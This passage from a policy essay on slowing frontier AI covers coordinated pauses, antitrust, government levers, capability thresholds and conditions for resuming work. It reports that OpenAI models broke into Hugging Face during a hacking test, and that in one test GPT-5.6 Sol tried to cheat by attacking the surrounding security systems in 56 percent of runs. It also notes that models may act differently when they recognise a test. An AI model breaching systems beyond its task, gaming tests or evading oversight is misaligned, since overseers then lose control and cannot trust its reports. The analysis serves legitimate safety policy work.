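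These forecasts measure the length of the delay, which Anthropic mainly wanted to use for security and alignment. Six weeks could be well worth having if it prevented someone from stealing the model, but it is a tiny slowdown. Gould and Bostock conclude that even the wider proposals would not provide the extra year or two that Amodei had hoped for in September.

Outsiders also had trouble judging how much Anthropic had given up. One reader of the LessWrong post asked whether the company might have just finished pretraining other models and would have moved on to later stages of training anyway. Another replied that if the announcement were a cover for racing ahead, someone would blow the whistle. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, who should be much better able to check. Without them, a rival deciding whether to slow down would have little more evidence than those two readers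 had.

### Pausing together

In *Coordinated pausing* (2023), Alaga and Schuett proposed a way for developers to stop at the same time. The companies would test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding weaknesses in computer systems or developing biological weapons. If a model failed, its developer would stop training it and would not release it. The developer would also stop work on similar models, restrict access to any it had already released, and not publish related research. Other developers would be told of the result and do the same with their own similar models. They would all resume only after the danger had been analyzed, precautions had been put in place and certain safety thresholds had been met.

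Alaga and Schuett's scheme differs from the 2023 open letter because a test result starts the pause, and different results could start separate pauses. It also changes the incentives. If one company discovers that its new model can break into well-defended networks and stops alone, its testing puts it at a disadvantage, while a rival whose model has the same ability may continue without testing for it. Under the scheme, the rival has to stop as well.

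The scheme still depends on companies running the tests honestly. Alaga and Schuett expected some not to, because testing takes time and companies want to release models quickly. They suggested protecting employees who report missed tests, or giving an outside body the right to see documents and interview staff. They also cited a survey of 51 experts in which 93 percent agreed that a laboratory should pause development if it detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities. That is strong support for the principle, but weak evidence of what those experts' employers would do with a valuable model.

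Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme, and antitrust law affects each differently. In the loosest, each developer decides for itself whether to pause, under public pressure. This version is probably the safest legally, but it gives rivals the least assurance. If developers instead sign an agreement to pause together, they might violate antitrust law, which is the question Amodei and Sacks argued about. Good intentions might not protect the developers. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court ruled against a professional society that had banned competitive bidding, although the society argued that the ban protected public safety.

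Another version uses a single auditor, which tests every developer's models and warns all its clients when a model fails. Alaga and Schuett thought a third party might avoid some of the antitrust concerns. Each company would have a contract with the auditor but none with its rivals, although a court might still ask whether the contracts together amounted to an agreement among the rivals. In the last version, a law requires both the tests and the pause. This largely removes the antitrust problem, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring.

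The White House accord of September 2026 would probably give companies little defense against antitrust claims, because it creates no legally binding rules, as Kanchwala (2026) reports in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*. A promise by the administration not to prosecute wouldn't fully protect them either, since states and injured customers can also bring antitrust cases. A secure exemption would have to come from Congress.

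Companies could do a good deal without one. Those frightened enough to be in the right-hand column of the table most need information about one another, and a developer can let evaluators publish their findings without agreeing with anyone to limit what it sells.

### The limits of a funding pause

The 2014 pause worked through grants, which frontier developers do not need. A similar pause for AI would mostly affect universities.

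Even in biology, the U.S. government says it cannot control all research through grants. The first footnote of its July 2026 policy says that stopping all dangerous gain-of-function research by American organizations requires "additional statutory action". An interagency working group will explore what to do about privately funded research.

The policy uses federal funding to extend oversight well beyond the projects the government pays for. A university that accepts federal money for life sciences must check all its life sciences research against the policy's definitions, including projects that a company or foundation pays for. Each year it must tell its main federal funder in the field about any privately funded project that meets those definitions. A company laboratory that takes no federal money is only "strongly encouraged" to adopt similar oversight. It can decline without breaking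 the policy, but if it later wants federal grants or contracts, it may be unable to get them.

The policy also doesn't cover most purely computational research. A scientist may use software to design a new form of a pathogen without falling under the ban, unless the work involves a foreign country, institution or person that the government has listed as a concern. The ordinary rules apply once somebody proposes to create the pathogen. This boundary is sensible for laboratory research, because a design on a computer cannot infect anyone, but it would make little sense for frontier AI, where the model itself may be dangerous, as it was when OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face.

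The government therefore could not deal with frontier AI by extending the July policy. It would have to reach organizations that do not want its grants and regulate computation that the policy deliberately excludes.

### What could replace grants

An agency could withhold grants from every biologist at once without first proving that anyone had done harm. No single tool would give the government the same power over AI companies, but several would give it part of that power.

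A statute would do the most, because it could set the same penalty for every developer in the country. In November Amodei proposed letting the government block the training, internal use or release of a frontier model if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Lifland agrees that the government should have this power. He expects bitter arguments over individual decisions because the science of risk assessment is still poor, but would rather have those arguments than trust companies to weigh the risks of their own work. The main difficulty is getting Congress to act. Most American AI regulation has so far come from the states, and Amodei wants any federal law to leave them free to be stricter in most areas.

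Procurement is the nearest equivalent to a grant. An agency could buy AI only from developers that accept outside testing, much as the July policy hints that biology laboratories might lose federal contracts. Officials might be able to do this fairly quickly. But a developer with many private customers could give up its federal sales, and an agency that needed the best available model would suffer from refusing to buy it. In the two-company example, losing federal sales looks more like the penalty of 15 than the one of 25, so procurement could support an agreement between companies that already wanted to slow down but would not stop a company determined to race.

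Developers need chips at least as much as biologists needed grants. Lifland favors a cap on the computing power a company can use for AI research. Officials could apply the cap before anyone knew what the next model could do, without having to show that a particular model was dangerous, but it would also slow harmless research. Existing export controls impose no such cap, because they restrict what foreigners can buy, not what an American company does with chips at home.

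Liability would make developers pay for some of the harm they cause to others. If a court could charge the lone racer in the middle column for its rival's expected loss of 20, racing would be worth only 40, and the company would slow down as long as its rival did. Courts do not normally make companies pay for a risk before it causes harm. Amodei wants to keep ordinary liability alongside new regulation, and he would not let a company escape a lawsuit just by showing that it had followed the rules. Mowshowitz agrees that liability is vital but says it is not enough on its own.

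A statute that gave officials some control over computing power would probably come closest to the leverage that grants gave them in biology. Procurement rules and liability would also help, especially before Congress passed such a statute, but a developer that expected to win the race might accept the cost of both.

### The cryptography request

Officials can ask researchers to stop work even when they have no law or grant with which to compel them. In 2014 the White House asked privately funded virologists to stop their experiments. It apparently made a similar request to AI companies in 2026, though the facts are in dispute.

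The New York Times reported on 3 December that the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to halt their cryptography research. According to Faisal's summary of the story (*NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, 2026), the agency wanted any further work confined to a small team that coordinated closely with it. The newspaper relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter.

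VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the government they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that might help break encryption. They had not broken it, but they thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Officials feared, among other things, that China might steal the work. VandeHei also reports that the administration asked for a pause, but he could not establish whether every company had complied.

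Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said in a joint statement on 5 December that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but that these posed no immediate threat to the public. The companies had reported the weaknesses promptly and consulted the government about what to disclose and when. They had also restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models, and decided not to publish their methods. They did not announce a pause, and justified their testing as a way to give defenders time. They cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research would not keep adversaries from making similar discoveries.

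Three days later, the NSA disputed claims that it had asked for a pause (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*).

If officials did make the request, the companies seem to have agreed to secrecy more readily than to stopping. Secrecy was a relatively small sacrifice because they also had commercial reasons to protect their most capable models, while a halt might have lost them a lead in an important field. The statement doesn't rule out that they had moved the research to a small team, which would have satisfied part of the reported request. Outsiders cannot tell whether they did, which is a serious weakness of a private request. In 2026 people could not even agree on whether anyone had asked the companies to stop, whereas in 1974 everyone could read the Berg letter and notice if a colleague published a forbidden experiment.

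The NSA had one advantage over Berg's committee because both companies reported to the government. Officials knew both sets of findings and could have told each company whether the other was holding back, which is close to the role Alaga and Schuett gave to a common auditor. This might have worked well with companies whose main fear was being the only one to stop.

Officials may also have more influence than a request alone would give them. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them, "like a secret regulatory regime". The public terms that Basu had summarized in September were much less strict. Companies presumably have reasons to cooperate even without a specific law, including federal contracts and the hope of avoiding harsher rules.

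VandeHei thinks this is "smart, proactive thinking". It may well have been the best available response to an urgent problem, and the NSA has technical skills that few other agencies have. But outsiders cannot check whether officials treat rival companies equally, or whether a rejected model was dangerous. Amodei's proposed law would require a defined administrative process to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". P3CO had a published process, but auditors still complained about how little they could learn from it.

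### If China does not slow down

Suppose the second company in the example is Chinese. American regulators cannot fine it, and American evaluators cannot inspect it. If it races, an American company with moderate fear gets 20 by racing and nothing by slowing down. The American company loses the same amount whether it slows because of its own promise or because Congress orders it to, so the China objection applies to both ways of deciding.

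How much Chinese competition matters depends on the length of the slowdown. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. The forecasters estimate that Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining would use up a few days of that lead, and its 14-day waiting period would use up a few weeks. According to Lifland, even the 60-to-90-day wait that Amodei wants the law to require would postpone the full automation of AI research by only about two months. American companies could apparently stay ahead despite all of these delays. It would be harder for them to stay ahead through the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for in September, which is longer than the lead he describes. Competition from China is therefore a real obstacle to delays long enough to reduce the danger substantially, though it doesn't justify refusing short ones.

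Policy could change the size of the lead, however. Amodei supports three bills on advanced chips (Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security), and Mowshowitz agrees with him that the United States has ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. Better security might help too. An American slowdown would also slow Chinese developers if they depend partly on stealing or copying American work, but not if they can make the same discoveries by themselves. Both possibilities came up in the cryptography dispute, in which officials feared theft, while Anthropic and OpenAI pointed out that "American labs are not the only research labs".

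Lifland thinks it would take many years of slowdown to make the risk very small, so he does not believe the United States can manage it alone. He wants the country to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China insisted on racing, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing, while the government tried to slow China down. Amodei rejects such a pause, partly because he fears authoritarian states would get ahead.

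Foreign competition was less of a problem for biologists and their funders than it is for AI companies. The July 2026 policy can only encourage other countries to stop dangerous experiments that they pay for themselves. But the United States could pause its own experiments in 2014 without losing an industry, because a foreign laboratory that enhances a virus does not take customers from an American one. A foreign company that builds a better AI model may take customers from its American rivals and give its government a military advantage.

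The American government would have to negotiate any agreement with China, however the United States made its own decision. A company can promise to slow down, but it cannot negotiate for its competitors or offer China a law that binds them. One signer of *Pacing the Frontier* wrote that measures of this kind would work only if countries adopted them internationally. The two governments have done much less so far. In September 2026 the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which might help contain an accident but would not limit what either country builds.

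## Which work to stop, and when to let it resume

Any law or treaty that slows AI development will have to state which work must stop and what would allow it to resume. In biology, people have used three kinds of definition. The Berg letter of 1974 named types of experiment. In 2014 the White House described an expected result, a virus more harmful to mammals or more transmissible among them. Under the July 2026 policy, the definition also depends on how much damage the result could do to society. With each change, scientists had to predict more to know whether a rule applied to them.

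| | Types of experiment (1974) | Expected result (2014) | Consequences for society (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the scientist must judge | Which DNA she is joining to which | How the virus is likely to change | How the organism is likely to change, and what damage could follow |
| Doubtful work left out | Large-scale production, which Asilomar added | Some hybrid bat coronaviruses | Outcomes that experts think highly unlikely |
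| Harmless or useful work included | Most of what it covered, as far as anyone knows | Animal studies needed to test MERS treatments | Possibly much routine research on drug resistance |

### When the proposer classifies the work

The Berg letter listed the experiments to defer, so other biologists did not have to estimate the danger themselves, and a breach was easy to recognize. But such a list can cover only the dangers people have thought of.

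A rule based on an experiment's expected result comes closer to what people fear. But scientists do experiments because they do not know how they will turn out, and the person best placed to guess is usually the one who wants to go ahead.

A case from 2016 shows how deciding which work a pause covers can go wrong. The campaign group U.S. Right to Know obtained emails about the case and described them in *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show*. EcoHealth Alliance told NIH that its partners in Wuhan had already made two hybrid bat coronaviruses, and it proposed further work. NIH staff asked whether the funding pause applied. EcoHealth replied that the hybrids were only "SARS-like", and that the main virus in them "has never been demonstrated to infect humans". In its letter, EcoHealth cited a study from three months earlier but did not mention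 its conclusion that such viruses could infect people directly. One NIH reviewer agreed that the hybrids were "technically not covered", and several others replied that they had no concerns.

EcoHealth later reported that, in mice carrying human genes, one hybrid was far more infectious than the original virus, though it disputes that the virus's growth was enhanced. The hybrids were too different from the pandemic virus to have caused Covid-19. U.S. Right to Know is hostile to this kind of research, but the emails it quotes are fairly clear about the reasoning. The reviewers relied heavily on assurances from EcoHealth, which would have had to stop part of its project if they had disagreed. They also treated a lack of evidence of danger as a reason to leave the work outside the pause.

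Under the July 2026 policy, the scientist still makes the first judgement, though the penalties now give her more reason to be cautious. The open-ended definition makes that judgement harder. The U.S. Government tells her to consider risks that are "biological, physical, technological, informational, epistemic, etc.", and losses to tourism, hunting and fishing can count towards the total damage. A microbiologist has no special knowledge of most of this. But a test this broad may cover a danger nobody has thought to list.

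### Computing power

For AI, the nearest thing to a list is a limit on the computing power used to train a model. A developer knows how much it will use before training starts, and an inspector can estimate the amount reasonably well from the number of chips and how long they run.

In his June 2026 proposal, Amodei used a threshold of computing power only to decide which models outsiders must test. It suits that purpose well, because a harmless model above the threshold would only have to undergo a test. It would be a much worse basis for stopping work, because two models trained with the same computing power may have quite different abilities, and any fixed number becomes outdated as developers learn to get more from the same chips. A regulator could keep lowering the threshold, but would need tests of the models themselves to know how far to lower it.

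### Measured capability

OpenAI has already paused some work on a model because of its measured ability. Its Preparedness Framework, a set of internal safety rules, defines a "Critical" level of hacking ability. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a broad goal. On 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out this level for Astra, a model still in development. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements.

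This standard places the burden of proof better than NIH's reviewers did in 2016, when they left the bat viruses outside the pause because nobody had shown that they infected people. OpenAI, by contrast, began taking precautions before it had established that Astra was dangerous.

Later tests supported that caution. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) says that no way to compromise the network was deliberately planted. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. GPT-6 Astra then succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12. AISI's chief executive said his staff had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

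AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended. The results therefore do not show what members of the public could do with these models. However, one model failed completely and its successor succeeded every time, which shows that there may be little warning before a model crosses a capability threshold. Success rates on Zero Energy no longer distinguish the two newer models, but AISI can still compare their speed and cost. The median successful run took GPT-6 Astra 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra needed 15.4 hours and $168.

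The answer also depends on who does the testing. In September, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reported that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but had not successfully attacked fully hardened targets. OpenAI's own assessors had found working attacks on a hardened browser and operating system. AISI's test results, released in December, added a hardened network. The testers used different targets, so they may all be right. But a regulator relying on Irregular alone might have concluded in September that Astra was below the threshold.

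METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has a similar problem with its best-known measure, the time horizon. This is the length of task that a model completes about half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Suppose a law had required developers to stop training at a horizon of 24 hours. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, made 24 hours her median forecast for the best model at the end of the year. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) explains that by early March METR had estimated about 12 hours for a new Anthropic model, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The regulator could not have known whether the law applied to that model. The interval was so wide partly because the model could do nearly every task in the test.

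METR has since added longer tasks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours and that such capabilities were becoming harder to measure. Horizons had been doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, they would grow about 2.6-fold in the five months AISI needed to build Zero Energy, so a testing institute can easily fall behind while preparing its next test.

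Longer tasks do not remove all the uncertainty. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that if METR's estimates of human working time were off by as much as individual people differ, a model's horizon could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A model measured at 27 hours might actually be at 12 or 62. The doubling time was much steadier, changing by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. Regulators could therefore be more confident about how quickly models were improving than about whether a particular model had crossed a threshold.

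### Automation of AI research

The danger that most worries Amodei may appear before a company releases anything, so he proposes speed limits in his November essay to prevent "full recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems build better AI systems largely by themselves. Such a rule resembles the 2026 biology policy because both require someone to judge where a line of research is leading.

Outsiders have made one serious attempt to measure this, METR's assessment of Anthropic, which Mowshowitz (2026) summarizes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of about 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's contribution to the research probably explained most of the increase. With a range that wide, METR could not have said whether Anthropic was breaking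 a law that limited companies to double the earlier rate.

AI also doesn't speed up all parts of research equally. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The same models were far better at coding. A company might automate most of its programming while people still chose the research questions, and a regulator would have to decide how much of that counted as automating research. This trigger most directly targets the danger Amodei describes, but it is also the hardest to state as a rule.

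### Where containment carries over

The organizers of Asilomar wanted precautions to match the estimated risk, and AI developers have begun to do much the same. For its more capable models, OpenAI introduced isolated test environments, restricted access to networks and tools, and stronger protection for model weights. It also monitored Astra's reasoning for signs of risky behaviour. Work that did not meet the new standard had to wait, as did biologists who lacked a suitable laboratory. Anthropic gave a similar reason for delaying its next model in November. StanislavKrym quotes the company as requiring "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time".

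Developers also have a rough counterpart to the weakened bacteria of 1976 in models trained to refuse dangerous requests. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick the models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but Astra still failed to refuse about one request in twelve. The weakened bacteria also stayed weak if somebody carried them out of the laboratory, whereas a stolen model might not keep its safeguards. AISI tested Astra with its safeguards off, and a thief who had the weights could probably remove many of them too.

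The method works less well at the start of an AI project. A biologist knew beforehand whether her DNA came from a bird or a monkey and chose her laboratory accordingly, but a developer learns what a model can do only by training and testing it. OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra after a few days of evaluations, when the model already existed and some of the work on it fell below the new standard. The tests themselves can also be dangerous. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test of hacking ability.

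The 1976 Guidelines suggest a partial answer. A biologist working with unsorted DNA fragments had to assume that some were harmful until she examined them. A developer could assume that its next model will be more dangerous than its last, and put the stronger security in place before training begins. OpenAI seems to have done something like this when it held back larger training runs for future versions of Astra until it had set stricter requirements. But a developer would still have to guess how much more dangerous the next model might be, and GPT-5.6 Sol's complete failure on Zero Energy would have been a poor guide to Astra.

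### Seven months and thirty-eight

The 1974 moratorium lasted about seven months and the 2014 funding pause about 38. Neither ended because someone had shown that the experiments were safe. The biologists had announced a conference in advance, and they voted to resume when the safer organisms they were counting on were still mostly plans. The government had also set a schedule, but NIH did not lift its pause until HHS had a review procedure. A set date is easier to keep to than a procedure that officials still have to write, but people may not be ready by then.

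METR's doubling time of 3.6 months gives some idea of what halts of these lengths might mean in AI if one country or company stopped while others carried on at the present rate. In seven months, the length of the longest tasks that models elsewhere could manage would double about 1.9 times. That is roughly a fourfold increase, from tasks that take a person 27 hours to tasks that take two and a half working weeks. In 38 months it would double about 10.6 times, an increase of around 1,500-fold, to tasks that take a person about twenty working years.

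The second figure is an illustration, not a forecast, because small errors in the doubling time hardly affect the result over seven months but compound over 38.

| Doubling time | Growth in 7 months | Growth in 38 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 3.8-fold | 1,500-fold |
| 10 percent shorter | 4.5-fold | 3,400-fold |
| 10 percent longer | 3.4-fold | 770-fold |
| 6 months | 2.2-fold | 80-fold |

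The last row is close to the actual trend from 2019 to 2025, which Cotra describes as a little less than two doublings a year. The rate has changed so much recently that it could easily rise or fall within three years. Nobody has timed people on twenty-year tasks, and the human times for METR's existing long tasks are already more often guesses. The trend also comes largely from work whose results a computer can check. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a speed-up mainly in programming and mathematics, and warned that it might not extend to work that is harder to verify. Longer tasks are also not necessarily more dangerous.

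Even the most cautious row in the table would be a problem for anyone writing rules during a long halt. The bird-flu experiments that alarmed people in 2014 were much the same in 2017, so the subject changed little during the nineteen months NSABB spent on its advice. If AI development continued elsewhere, a committee that took as long would be writing about models that rival developers had far surpassed. A halt that included every developer would largely avoid this, because the models would change little.

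### Conditions for resuming

Some proposals would end a halt for reasons that have little to do with the models. The 2023 open letter asked for a pause of at least six months, and Sanders's bill would make developers wait for a new department to write its rules. Anyone could check whether either condition had been met. Lifland would let work resume if talks with China failed. He does not expect researchers to become confident within a year or two that they can control superintelligence.

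Other proposals would let work resume once the model had been made safer. Alaga and Schuett would let developers resume when a model met certain safety thresholds. They did not suggest what the thresholds should be, and they considered the point at which a model counts as failing to be one of the hardest parts of the scheme to define. They wanted pauses to be rare because they are so disruptive, but a test that models almost never failed might miss a dangerous one. In 2023 they knew of no established evaluation of whether a model could exploit software flaws. AISI now has a demanding one, but there is no agreement on what result would justify resuming.

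After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI stopped some of its frontier training for two weeks, then continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. It held back certain larger runs for longer. On 28 August it restarted a large run after putting new safety and security requirements in place, while some small experimental runs remained on hold. This gradual return is a little like Asilomar, where the less worrying experiments could resume first, but OpenAI wrote the requirements itself and decided when it had met them.

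OpenAI did publish some evidence, from tests in which a model faced a very hard task and could cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56 percent of the tests, and Astra never did. This is encouraging, although a model might behave differently if it recognized that it was being tested. Outsiders with enough access could repeat the experiment, but they could not tell from the finished model whether OpenAI had properly isolated the computers it used to train Astra, a question that was also part of the reason for the halt.

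AISI, a government tester, examined GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, before the model's release, and could switch off the safeguards to see what it was capable of. The public learned the results on 1 December, when the model was already on sale. But AISI was checking an ability and had no power to decide whether training should continue.

Somebody has to work inside a company to check its training as well, which is why Amodei regards embedded evaluators as the key to verifying any promise to slow down. METR's study of Anthropic was an early trial of such access. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives METR's overall conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR had insisted on the right to disclose any redactions and to say whether its findings depended on the missing material. Even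 with that material, METR's and Anthropic's researchers were quite unsure how to interpret much of what they saw.

Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a good reason to withhold it if the aim is to slow the field down. But those same developers would most need to see the evidence before they agreed to keep waiting.
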